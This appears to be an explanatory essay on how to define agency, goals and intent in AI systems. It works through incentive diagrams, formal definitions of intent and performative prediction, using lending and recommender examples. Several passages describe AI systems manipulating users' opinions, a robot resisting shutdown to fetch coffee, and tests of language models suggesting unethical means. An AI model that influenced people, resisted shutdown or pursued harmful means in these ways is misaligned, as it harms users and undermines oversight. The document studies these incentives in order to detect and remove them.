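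They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Engineers usually stop training such a system before they deploy it, which freezes its policy. It would pursue something else only if they retrained it in a different environment. On their account, the training process is therefore an agent, but the learned policy generally is not. Butlin also traces the goal to training, but holds that a reinforcement learner keeps its goals when training stops.

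Under this test, the lender's model is an agent only when considered together with its training process. The combined system would produce different scores if the scores affected borrowers differently, which makes it an agent, and its goal is a low loss. This doesn't show that the training process exploits its influence over borrowers, since a process that only tracked changes in their behavior would adapt too.

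Including the creation process may seem to let any artefact count as an agent, since even a hammer would have had another shape if nails were different. Kenton and colleagues accept this sort of result, and regard it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. But calling a system an agent may then mainly describe its engineers. To find out whether training itself contributes anything, an experimenter would have to change the system's effects without telling the staff and see whether the retrained model changes anyway, as the lender's scores would.

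A frozen language model is harder to classify. In Arghal and colleagues' grid experiments, nobody retrained the model between maps, yet it took different routes when the text described a different maze. People also adapt when told that the consequences of their actions have changed. The model counts as adapting its policy if the modeller treats the map as a mechanism, and as applying one fixed policy to a new input if the modeller treats the map as an observation.

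### Incentives to change users' opinions

Before this definition existed, researchers usually assumed they knew which part of a system was the agent and asked what it had reason to influence. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) considers a recommender that shows a user a series of posts and aims for as many clicks as possible. Its designers want it to show posts that suit the user's interests, but they don't want it to show polarising posts in order to make the user's clicks more predictable.

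Everitt and colleagues call the problem an *instrumental control incentive*. Let *U* be the number of clicks and *O* the user's opinion after reading. Take the best policy for getting clicks, and let *d* be some other choice of posts. *U*(*O*(*d*)) is the number of clicks if the user sees the posts that the best policy selects but holds the opinion that *d* would have produced. The recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion if, for every optimal policy, some *d* gives

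E[*U*(*O*(*d*))] ≠ E[*U*],

where E stands for the expected value. In other words, changing the opinion alone would change the expected clicks, and the recommender can change the opinion.

They prove that a causal graph allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the goal. The recommender's graph has this chain, since posts affect opinions and opinions affect clicks. The user's original opinion also affects clicks, but the posts come too late to change it, so there is no incentive to control it. The graph can't show how strong an incentive is. They also deliberately exclude side effects. If the best posts changed the user's opinion but the opinion had no effect on clicks, there would be no incentive, however large the change.

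Their remedy is to train a separate model of the user's preferences and reward the recommender for the clicks this model predicts instead of the user's actual clicks. The posts may still change the user's opinion, but the new opinion no longer affects the reward. The recommender still has an incentive to show posts the user would like, but according to the graph, it has no incentive to change anyone's opinions.

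### Where the click model came from

Kenton and colleagues found a gap in this reasoning when they added the system's mechanisms to the diagram. The reward depends on the click model, which designers commonly fit to records of what past users clicked. Posts had been changing those users' opinions too.

Suppose a platform shows each user one post in the morning and a political post in the evening. The morning post is either angry, with a 10% chance of a click, or neutral, with a 20% chance. In the records, users clicked the evening post 40% of the time after an angry morning post, because it had made them angry, and 20% of the time after a neutral one. A model fitted to these records predicts 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 clicks for a day that starts with the angry post and 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 for a day that starts with the neutral one, so the recommender picks the angry post. It makes this choice because of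 the angry post's effect on earlier users, even though it never receives any reward for what today's user does.

If angry posts no longer changed users' opinions, the records would show a 20% chance of an evening click after either post. Predicted clicks would become 0.3 for a day with the angry post and 0.4 for a day with the neutral one, so the recommender would switch to the neutral post. Kenton and colleagues treat this kind of adaptation, to a change in how the system's posts influence people, as evidence of goal-directed influence. Their graph has two arrows that the ordinary graph lacks, one from the mechanism of the user's changed opinion to the mechanism of predicted clicks, and another from there to the recommender's policy.

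Everitt and colleagues warned that the click model must predict what the original user would click, without "baking in" the changes that earlier posts cause. They suggested training it on how many clicks each post would get if offered individually. In the invented case, such a model would add 0.1 to 0.2 for the angry day, and the recommender would choose the neutral post. The design can therefore work as intended, but this depends on the click model's training data, which their diagram doesn't show. A recommender built from the diagram could have the incentive or lack it.

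*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), an earlier paper from the same line of research, also warns that removing the incentive to control one variable achieves little if another variable is a close proxy for it. For instance, a recommender with no incentive to change people's opinions might still have an incentive to change how long they stay on the site, and the same inflammatory posts might affect both.

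Kenton and colleagues conclude that researchers can trust incentive diagrams only when no mechanism other than a decision rule depends on another mechanism. This casts doubt on the method used in several studies, including *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), which treats the diagrams as able to establish the "categorical absence" of a reason to influence users. It doesn't refute any particular finding, since the mechanisms may well be independent in many systems.

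*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes the safer version of the design, in which the designers calculate the reward as though the user's preferences had developed without the recommender's influence, for example by holding them at their starting values. In one example, a robot tries to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is standing on the short path. With ordinary training, the robot learns to push the person into a river and gets a reward of 10. If the designers calculate the reward as though the person were still on the path, pushing gains nothing, and the robot takes the long path for a reward of 1. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot takes the short path.

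Farquhar and colleagues then tried the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grow fonder of whatever topics they see. Users' preferences drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But they still drifted, and even random recommendations caused some drift. This shows that removing the incentive to change people can leave a good part of the change as a side effect. It doesn't show how much real users drift, because the simulation assumes that users grow fonder of what they see, an assumption taken from earlier work by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike.

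### What an experimenter would need

The mouse is easy to test because an experimenter controls its surroundings. She can move the cheese and see where the mouse goes. To test the lender's system in the same way, she would have to change how the scores affect borrowers, wait until the loans were repaid or defaulted, retrain the model and compare the new scores with the old ones. She would also have to hold everything else fixed, including who applies. That would be difficult because applicants respond to interest rates, and those likely to repay may go to another bank.

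Rajcic and Søgaard illustrate this problem with two mice that are after the same cheese. If one walks away from it, the other has to work out whether this is a bluff or a poor sense of smell, so neither mouse's behaviour makes sense without the other's. The work needed to untangle such cases with known methods grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Kenton and colleagues expect their procedure to be most practical in software simulations, where experiments are easy to run. They also use it for thought experiments, such as their analysis of the recommender, which involved no experiment on real users.

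The procedure can also give wrong results when its assumptions fail. If a person and a household robot share a goal, it labels them a single agent. It can miss an agent whose choices affect its own goal only by changing how someone else decides. It also misses a system that would adapt only to a change nobody thought to try.

The experimenter must also choose which variables to include, and this choice affects which ones are labelled decisions and goals. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds the thermometer from it, and the thermometer may or may not give correct readings. If the graph includes all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the experimenter leaves out the blueprint, and the goal if she leaves out the readings. All three graphs are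 reasonable descriptions of the same events.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) builds on this point. It takes agency to require a boundary, actions that originate inside it, a goal, and behaviour that adapts to serve the goal, and argues that each of the four depends on a prior choice by the observer. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, so the observer needs a further principle to dismiss that goal as meaningless. Similarly, a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive only if the observer counts that as adapting. The argument is philosophical, and the paper leaves a formal proof to later work.

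Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this conclusion makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. They propose that a system can be an agent only if its own activity changes the rules by which it transforms its inputs, though meeting this condition isn't enough to make it one. A thermostat fails the condition because its rule stays the same however long it runs, and the lender's finished model fails for the same reason.

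But the lender's operation as a whole seems to meet the condition, since its loans produce the data that change its formula. So Kagan and colleagues also have to decide where the system ends before they can apply their condition, and they acknowledge that this boundary is often fuzzy. The choice need not make the result arbitrary, because once an observer has decided whether retraining is part of the system, whether the scores adapt is a matter of fact.

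Other researchers have kept the definition but refined it. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts it as "functional agency" but requires, among other things, that the system can represent how its actions relate to outcomes. The lender's training process has no such representation because it only compares scores with defaults. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a degree, measured by how well a goal predicts the system's behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard criticise this measure.

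### Goals that no single part has

*Discovering Agents* describes a puzzle about a common reinforcement learning design that joins a critic to an actor. The critic forecasts the reward each action would bring, and training adjusts it until its forecasts match the actual rewards. The actor takes the action with the highest forecast. Neither has the goal of a high reward, because the critic's goal is accuracy and the actor's is a high forecast, but together they plainly work towards one. A modeller who treats only the critic as an agent will wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the reward.

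The lender could build the same thing without meaning to. Suppose its model only forecasts the profit from Marta at each possible interest rate, and its decision rule picks the rate with the highest forecast. If borrowers began to respond differently to high rates, the retrained model would forecast different profits and the rule would pick different rates. The model and the rule together adapt in order to earn profit, so it would be misleading for the lender to defend the system as a mere predictor.

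Kenton and colleagues observed that one can also describe the actor and critic as a single agent pursuing reward, but they didn't say what justifies this simpler description. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) justifies it by counting a group as one agent when a simpler causal model, with a single decision-maker in place of the group, faithfully captures how the detailed model behaves, including under interventions. The actor and critic meet this condition.

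If a goal can be one that every outcome satisfies equally, then anything counts as an agent, even the rock in the pipe, because whatever it does is optimal. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two sets of circumstances, which the rock's does not.

This test gives some meaning to the claim that the lender's whole loop of forecasts, rates and retraining wants a class of people who pay more and default more. Anyone making the claim must show that the loop adapts to keep producing that class. Suppose a regulator caps interest rates. Borrowers like Marta pay less and default less, the retrained model lowers their scores, and the class shrinks, but nothing in the original lender's loop acts to restore it.

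## Intended outcomes and side effects

A system that works towards a goal can also cause effects that are not part of that goal. Suppose Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car next door. Bob intended to get the money. If he saw the car before he lit the fire, he foresaw that he would destroy it but didn't intend to, because that wasn't why he lit the fire. If the smoke also gave an asthma attack to a passer-by he knew nothing about, he caused the attack without foreseeing or intending it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024), the source of the garage and car example, formally defines the difference between intended outcomes and side effects for AI systems.

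The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe drew these distinctions in her 1957 book *Intention* by asking when a certain kind of "Why?" question applies to what someone does. In her best-known example, a man pumps poisoned water into a house. If he answers "Why?" by saying that he wants to kill the people inside, he poisons them intentionally. If he knows about the poison but only wants his wages, he poisons them knowingly but not intentionally. If he doesn't know the water is poisoned, he rejects the question, because he wasn't aware that he was poisoning anyone. Anscombe added that people can't choose their intentions by telling themselves a convenient story about what they are doing.

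Michael Bratman described intentions by their role in planning. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) summarises his view that an agent who intends something works out how to achieve it, rejects plans that conflict with it, and keeps track of whether they are succeeding. An observer can look for this behaviour as well as considering Bob's own account. If Bob had intended to destroy the car, he would have made sure that it was parked there, rejected any plan to light the fire while Alice was out driving, and perhaps tried again if the car had survived. The lender's managers do nothing like this to bring about Marta's default, and they keep track of defaults in order to reduce them.

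Computer scientists have built planning programs on Bratman's ideas. According to Ward and colleagues, these programs usually treat intention as a basic component and are hard to combine with learning from data. A recommender trained on millions of clicks has no list of plans to inspect.

### Direct and oblique intent

Criminal lawyers use "intent" more broadly than Anscombe did. *Direct intent* means acting in order to bring something about. *Oblique intent* covers a side effect that the person knows is almost certain. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) takes the standard example from the Law Commission of England and Wales. A man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He isn't trying to kill the passengers, but he knows they will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes.

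If a defendant's aim was not to kill, a jury in England and Wales may find that he intended to kill only if it is sure that death or serious injury was a virtually certain result of his actions and that he realised this. The Model Penal Code, which many US states have adopted at least in part, calls this acting "knowingly" and ranks it just below acting "purposely" and above recklessness and negligence.

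The bomb may also be unreliable. If it has a 1.5% chance of exploding, the passengers will probably live, so their deaths aren't virtually certain. Yet the man can get his money only if the bomb explodes, and then they die. Ashton therefore proposes two tests, either of which is enough for oblique intent. Let *s* be the side effect, *o* the outcome the person directly intends, and *C* a threshold close to certainty. Given the action, the tests are

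P(*s*) > *C*  or  P(*s* | *o*) > *C*.

With the unreliable bomb, the first probability is 0.015. The second, the chance of the deaths if the man gets what he wants, is 1, so he obliquely intends the deaths.

The lender's case depends on how one describes the side effect, and the formula doesn't determine which description to use. A high rate makes Marta's default more likely but far from certain, so her default fails both tests. But if the lender charges high rates to ten thousand people, it may be almost certain that some of them will default because of the rate. If the managers know this, they obliquely intend that some borrowers default, though they don't obliquely intend any particular borrower's default.

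### Requirements for a definition that fits algorithms

Ashton has also drawn up seven requirements (summarised by Ward and colleagues) for a legal definition of intent that could apply to algorithms. The agent must foresee that its action could cause the outcome, but the outcome need not be likely. An assassin who fires from a great distance intends to kill even if he will probably miss, and whether or not he succeeds.

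Whether an outcome is foreseeable depends on the agent's own beliefs. In a much-discussed example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian.

An agent that intends an end must also intend the steps needed to achieve it. A robot sent to fetch coffee intends to get the beans and work the machine. If it can't fetch the coffee without resisting being switched off, it intends to resist too. An agent intends a future result of its future actions only if it has committed to those actions. The definition of intent must also allow for oblique intent.

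The legal philosopher R. A. Duff held that someone intends an outcome if they want it, believe that their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The belief requirement is hard for many AI systems to meet. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) asks whether a "model-free" reinforcement learner, which learns which actions lead to reward without learning to predict their effects, can meet Duff's conditions. Its reward could stand in for wanting, and training makes it more likely to choose actions that bring about rewarded outcomes. But the paper grants that calling this learned tendency a belief may be too loose a use of the word.

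### Would the agent still have acted?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that someone intends an outcome if they would not have acted had the action made no difference to it. To work out what that person would have done instead, they assume that people always choose the action with the highest expected *utility*, which measures how much a person values the results.

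Ashton applies their definition to the reliable version of the bomb. The owner of the aircraft gets 100 from the insurance payment, 1 from going shopping instead, and some negative amount *k* from the deaths. Planting the bomb is worth 100 + *k*. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, going shopping would be worth 101 and the owner would do that instead, so he intends to get the payment. If the passengers were going to die anyway but the insurer paid nothing, going shopping would be worth only 1 + *k*. The owner would still plant the bomb, so he doesn't directly intend the deaths. Ashton questions such calculations because they require a utility for every combination of outcomes, including impossible ones such as a payment without an explosion.

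The simple idea fails when someone has two sufficient reasons. Suppose a man plants a bomb to kill Rufus and Sibella, and either death would be reason enough. If Rufus were going to die anyway, the man would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. So the simple idea implies that he intended neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if they were all going to happen anyway, would make some alternative at least as good as the chosen act. Here that set contains both deaths, so he intended both.

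Whether an outcome is intended also depends on the alternatives. A philanthropist can fund a programme for five schools and four clinics, or one for two schools and five clinics. He values each school or clinic at 1, and running either programme costs 1. The first programme is worth 8 and the second 6, so he picks the first. If the five schools were going to get support anyway, the second programme would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, and he would switch. So when the second programme is the alternative, he intends to help only the schools.

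The first programme can also be compared with doing nothing, which would be worth 5 if someone else supported the schools, 4 if someone else supported the clinics, and 9 if someone else supported both. Only the last of these exceeds the first programme's value of 8, so on this comparison he intended to help both, which seems right. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore let the modeller choose a *reference set* of alternatives, such as doing nothing or doing what society expects.

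The modeller also has to choose the variables. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If hitting the man and killing him are separate variables, the person who pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, they intend to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is right when the person can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. But someone could still turn an awkward means into a side effect by splitting it into finer variables.

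So far the definition identifies the variables an agent intends to affect, such as whether a patient lives, but not the outcomes the agent intends. A surgeon whose patient dies in a dangerous operation intended to affect whether the patient lived, but didn't intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an intended outcome must be the best of those the agent thinks the action could produce. They concede that this sounds odd when the best outcome is unlikely, since someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win the jackpot but hardly intends to.

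Ward and colleagues find a more serious fault in the rule about the best outcome. Suppose a recommender gets utility when people watch, and the best possible outcome is that a user falls asleep with the app running. The recommender can't make anyone fall asleep, yet the rule counts people's watching as intended only when they are asleep, and not when the recommender's choice of programme keeps them watching.

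### When another policy would do just as well

Ward and colleagues repair this by asking about particular outcomes in particular circumstances. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if, once that outcome was going to happen anyway, some alternative policy would have been just as good for the agent. In slightly simplified notation, the condition is

E[*U*(π)] ≤ E[*U*(π′, with *Y* = *Y*(π) in *W*)].

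Here π is the policy the agent follows, and π′ is an alternative from the reference set. *U* is the agent's total utility, and E is the expected value, an average over everything the agent is unsure about. *Y* is the set of outcomes under test, and *Y*(π) is how they turn out when the agent follows π. *W* is the set of circumstances in which the outcomes are certain to turn out that way.

The left side is what the agent expects from its actual policy. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if, in the circumstances *W*, the outcomes in *Y* still turned out as they would have under π. *Y* and *W* must also be as small as possible, because an outcome or circumstance was not part of the agent's reason if the inequality still holds without it.

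Bob intended to get the insurance money, because if he were going to get it anyway, leaving his garage alone would be at least as good as burning it. He didn't intend to destroy Alice's car, because if a falling tree were going to crush it anyway, leaving the garage alone would still earn him nothing. The inequality also holds if *Y* contains both the money and the car, but the car is removed from *Y* because the money alone is enough.

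The definition covers only direct intent, so the verdict is the same whether or not Bob noticed the car. Ward and colleagues say the definition meets all of Ashton's requirements except the one about oblique intent. By Ashton's tests, Bob obliquely intended the car's destruction if he knew the fire would almost certainly cause it.

### The recommender in numbers

Ward and colleagues' main example is a recommender that scores 1 if a user watches and 0 otherwise. Half the users like comedy and half like drama. They watch programmes that suit their taste, but everyone watches addictive ones. A recommender that always shows addictive programmes therefore has an expected score of 1. If it always showed comedy instead, only half the users would watch, and its expected score would be 0.5.

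To test whether the recommender intended people to watch, suppose everyone was going to watch whatever it showed. Always showing comedy would then also score 1, so the inequality would change from 1 ≤ 0.5, which is false, to 1 ≤ 1, which is true. The recommender therefore intended people to watch.

Suppose addictive programmes also leave users feeling worse the next morning, but feeling worse doesn't affect what they watch. If users were going to feel worse anyway, always showing comedy would still score 0.5. The inequality fails, so the recommender didn't intend to make them feel worse.

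| Policy | Expected score | Score if everyone watches anyway | Score if everyone feels worse anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always addictive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always comedy | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Ward and colleagues generalize this result, proving that an agent can intend an outcome only if a chain of causes runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. Everitt and colleagues give the same condition for an instrumental control incentive. Such an incentive concerns what the best policies could gain by controlling something, whereas intention concerns why the agent chose its policy.

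If people who felt worse watched more the next evening, the harm would affect the recommender's score. The recommender might then intend to make them feel worse as a means, just as the robot intends to get the beans. The harm may be equally bad whether it is intended or a side effect, so telling the two cases apart requires knowing whether it affects the score.

Because *W* must be kept small, which outcomes count as intended depends on the alternative policy. Compared with always showing comedy, the recommender intended only the drama fans to watch, since the comedy fans would have watched anyway. If the alternative is always showing drama, it intended the comedy fans to watch. It never intends anyone to "watch" by falling asleep with the app running, because it can't affect that.

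A third policy, showing each user what they like, also scores 1. The goal of maximising watch time explains why the recommender selects addictive programmes over endless comedy, but not why it selects them over programmes that people enjoy. Those two policies score equally, so some accident of training may have decided between them. A company that removed the addictive programmes would lose no watch time in this example, though real platforms might lose some.

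### Inferring intent from behaviour

Applying the definition requires knowing the agent's utility and its beliefs about what causes what, and engineers often know neither. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version, which builds on the definition of agents in *Discovering Agents*. An experimenter makes an outcome certain and checks whether the system changes its policy. If the policy changes, the system intended the outcome, again provided that the set of outcomes is as small as possible. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the system always chooses the best policy, however its surroundings change, and departs from an alternative policy only to gain something.

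Real systems are seldom so consistent. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives three reasons a system may not follow the best policy for an outcome it intends: imperfect training, compromise between goals, and differences between the training and real environments. It proposes a graded measure, on which a system shows intention towards an outcome if its policy is close to the best one for reaching that outcome.

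Ward and colleagues first applied the behavioural version to other researchers' experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles to collect a coin. One program, trained on the usual levels, where the coin is always at the far right, kept running to the right even when the experimenters put the coin directly in front of it. Getting the coin made no difference to its policy, so it hadn't intended to get it. Another program, trained on levels with the coin in many places, stopped heading for the end of the level once the coin was in front of it, so it had intended to get the coin. Ward and colleagues couldn't check every possible set of outcomes, so strictly the first result shows only that the coin alone wasn't a sufficient reason.

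The researchers then tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call the emergency number and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended aspirin. By the behavioural definition, it had intended the user to get emergency help. In another test, they told the model to make the user say "banana". It gave hints about a long yellow fruit, and stopped when the user mentioned a banana but not when the user mentioned an apple.

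*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to more models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral, using multiple-choice questions written by GPT-4. For example, a user has a headache, and a helpful model might suggest a painkiller. The researchers then add that the user has already taken one. If the model switches to another helpful answer, such as resting in a quiet room, it counts as having intended the user to take a painkiller. The smallest models scored lowest. GPT-4, the larger Claude models and the largest Llama and Mistral models had nearly perfect scores.

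Another set of questions tested whether models would use unethical means to reach a goal. In one, the user wants a better job, but the only suitable one belongs to their boss. The model can suggest that the user talk to the boss about their ambitions or spread rumours about the boss. The researchers then remove the obstacle and see whether the model stops suggesting rumours. Llama-13b-chat got the lowest score for unethical intent. But it and a smaller model from the same family typically chose the unethical option with or without the obstacle, so their answers did not change. A model can therefore score low on this test by choosing the unethical option whether or not it helps.

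These results also call for caution because telling a model that something has happened is different from making it happen, and it adds words to the prompt. A model may stop recommending the painkiller simply because people rarely recommend what someone has just taken. That could still be a sign of intent, or it could be a habit of conversation.

### How much counts as intent

Ward and colleagues admit that the behavioural version may ascribe intent to any system that adapts when an outcome becomes certain, which is a very broad range of systems. They think it suits a system better the more closely the system resembles a rational agent. They argue that GPT-4 comes close enough because it adapts to many different tasks, but they say it is unclear how far language models meet the assumption of rationality.

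When applied to language models, one test for intention counts any change in the meaning of the answer as a change of policy. By that standard, even a thermostat has intentions, because it turns the heating off when the sun warms the room. Requiring a change in the rule itself, as *Discovering Agents* does, excludes the thermostat but doesn't settle the case of a frozen language model.

In *Algorithmic Intent*, a LessWrong forum post, Zack_M_Davis (2020) defends a broad definition. He argues that when behaviour systematically achieves a recognisable goal, something must cause it to, and that "intent" is a good name for that cause. He points out that computers sort lists without consciously wishing to put anything in order. A reader objected that, under this definition, pale skin would show an intention to get more vitamin D from the sun. Another replied that the word should apply only where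 assuming a goal makes the behaviour much easier to describe, which is Dennett's view again. This reply excludes pale skin, but leaves "intent" with little of the meaning it has for Anscombe or a court.

Ward and colleagues report a case in which their own test for intent gives an implausible answer. GPT-4 translates a French text into English at a user's request. The text contains instructions for making C-4, an explosive. If the user adds that they already know how to make C-4, the model refuses. Because it refuses when the user's knowledge is already certain, the test implies that it translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives.

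They suggest two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user mentioned C-4, just as Louis didn't recognise his uncle. In that case it didn't intend to teach anyone about explosives. Or it may have recognised them all along, and the mention of C-4 led it to give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case, they say, it may have intended to teach the user.

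The second explanation doesn't seem to support that conclusion either. If the model translated the text to be helpful, the user's knowledge of explosives may still have been a side effect. The test was flawed because the added sentence both made the outcome certain and named the explosive. A researcher could separate these effects by adding a sentence that names C-4 without saying that the user knows how to make it. If the model refused that request too, its refusal wouldn't show whether it had intended the user to learn. A similar control would help with the ambulance and painkiller examples.

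### A predictor that scores only on accuracy

The lender's finished model has no obvious utility, but suppose its utility is 1 for each correct forecast and 0 for each wrong one. When the lender tests the model on old files, the borrowers have already repaid or defaulted, so the forecasts can't change their behaviour. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent doesn't intentionally cause an outcome that would be the same under every policy, so the model doesn't intend to influence these borrowers. The same is true for new borrowers if the lender charges everyone the same rate and makes no other use of the forecast.

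Once the forecast sets Marta's rate, it affects her behaviour, which in turn affects the accuracy score. This causal chain makes intent possible but doesn't establish it. Suppose Marta has a 90% chance of defaulting at the high rate and a 30% chance at the ordinary one. Forecasting "default" gives her the high rate and is right 90% of the time, while forecasting "repay" gives her the ordinary rate and is right 70% of the time. A predictor that has this information and the goal of being accurate will forecast "default".

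Surprisingly, the definition implies that the predictor doesn't intend the borrower to default. If she were going to behave as she does at the high rate anyway, a forecast of "repay" would be right only 10% of the time, so the definition would require 0.9 ≤ 0.1, which is false. The predictor would still forecast "default", because its score depends on matching what she does. It does have an instrumental control incentive in Everitt and colleagues' sense, because its score would fall to 30% if it forecast "default" and she behaved as she would at the ordinary rate. Someone who thinks this predictor plainly intends to make its forecast come true could treat the example as an objection to the definition.

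The result changes if one forecast makes a later one easier to get right. Suppose the model forecasts each year whether Marta will miss a payment, and next year it will forecast that she does. If it also forecasts a missed payment this year, it has a 60% chance of being right this year, and the high rate gives it a 90% chance next year. If it forecasts that she will pay on time this year, its chances are 70% this year and 50% next year. The first policy scores 1.5 on average and the second 1.2. But if next year's payments were going to turn out as they do under the first policy anyway, the second would score 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6 and beat the first. A predictor that chose the first policy for its total score therefore intended Marta to miss a payment next year.

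The training of the lender's model gives no evidence that the model chooses a forecast to make a later one easier, because training does not reward a forecast for that effect. To show intent, an experimenter would have to make next year's payments independent of this year's forecast and find that this year's forecast changed as a result.

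## How repeated prediction steers people without aiming to

The lender's training doesn't reward a forecast for its effect on borrowers. But each year's data contain the effects of the previous year's forecasts, so repeated retraining can still push borrowers in one direction. Suppose the lender announces that applicants like Marta have a default risk of *q* and sets their interest rate to match. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that their true risk then becomes

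0.3 + 0.6*q*.

If the lender announces no risk, borrowers pay the ordinary rate and 30% default. If it announces that default is certain, they pay the highest rate and 90% default.

The lender starts at *q* = 0. Since 30% of borrowers default, the retrained model forecasts 0.3 the next year. This forecast raises the interest rate, which raises the true risk to 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.48. The next three forecasts are 0.48, 0.588 and about 0.653. Each round closes 40% of the remaining gap to 0.75, and after ten rounds the forecast is about 0.745. It goes no higher than 0.75, because that is the only forecast that equals the risk it produces. A lender that started at *q* = 1 would approach the same value from above, through 0.9, 0.84 and 0.804.

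At 0.75 the forecast is exactly right, and the borrowers are far worse off than they were at 0.3.

Economists argued about such forecasts long before machine learning. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), recounts that Oskar Morgenstern thought in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible, because an authoritative forecast would change the economy it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that some forecast must come true even after publication, provided that the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. On a plot of outcome against forecast, any unbroken curve across the square must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal. The lender's line runs from 0.3 to 0.9 and meets the diagonal at 0.75. The theorem does not establish whether people are better off at that point.

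### Stable and optimal forecasts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought this idea into machine learning in the paper from which the survey takes its title. The usual theory assumes that a model's data come from a fixed source, whatever the model predicts. They replace this source with a *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the data that result when an organisation uses a model with parameters θ. A model's *performative risk* is its expected loss on the data it produces:

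PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from D(θ).

Here *z* is one person's details and outcome, and ℓ is the loss for that person. A model is a *stable point* if no other model has a lower loss on the data the first one produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. The *optimum* is the model with the lowest performative risk.

The lender's stable point is 0.75. The optimum is the forecast that minimizes expected loss, where the loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 for a repayment). If the true risk is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected loss is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term comes from the uncertainty that remains even with a perfect forecast, and the second from misstating the risk. With *p* = 0.3 + 0.6*q*, the sum simplifies to 0.3 − 0.2*q*².

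| Announced risk | True risk | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.282 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Predicting certain default gives the lowest squared error, because nearly everyone in the group then defaults and the group is easy to predict. This forecast also overstates the risk and harms borrowers the most. The honest forecast would have the lowest squared error if forecasts couldn't affect outcomes, but here it doesn't because they can.

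Retraining alone doesn't lead to the optimum. When the lender announces 0.75, 75% of the borrowers in its new data default. On those data, a forecast of 1 would have an error of 0.25, compared with 0.1875 for a forecast of 0.75. The lender could only discover that the error would fall to 0.10 by announcing 1 and waiting for the results. Some training methods try out such forecasts and keep the ones that work, but a lender that only refits its model each year does not.

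Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if small changes in the model cause small enough changes in the data. How small depends on the loss. The loss must curve upwards on either side of the best model, so that neighbouring models fit the data clearly worse, and its slope must not change too much when the data change. In their notation the condition is ε < γ/β, where ε limits how far the data shift for a given change in the model, γ measures the curvature, and β measures how sensitive the slope is to the data. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the effect of the forecast must be below 1. The lender's effect is 0.6, which meets the condition and is also why 60% of the gap remains after each round.

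If a forecast affects the outcome too strongly, retraining may never settle. In one example, the outcome is always 0 when the forecast is above one half and always 1 when it is below, so the retrained forecast alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Traffic forecasts can have a milder version of this problem, since drivers who read that a road is clear will fill it.

When the effect is weak, the stable point and the optimum are close together. If Marta's true risk were 0.3 + 0.05*q*, retraining would settle at about 0.316 and the optimum would be about 0.306, a difference too small to worry much about. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general limit on the distance between the two points, which shrinks as the effect weakens. For the original lending example, the limit is 1.2, which is uninformative because two forecasts between 0 and 1 can't be more than 1 apart.

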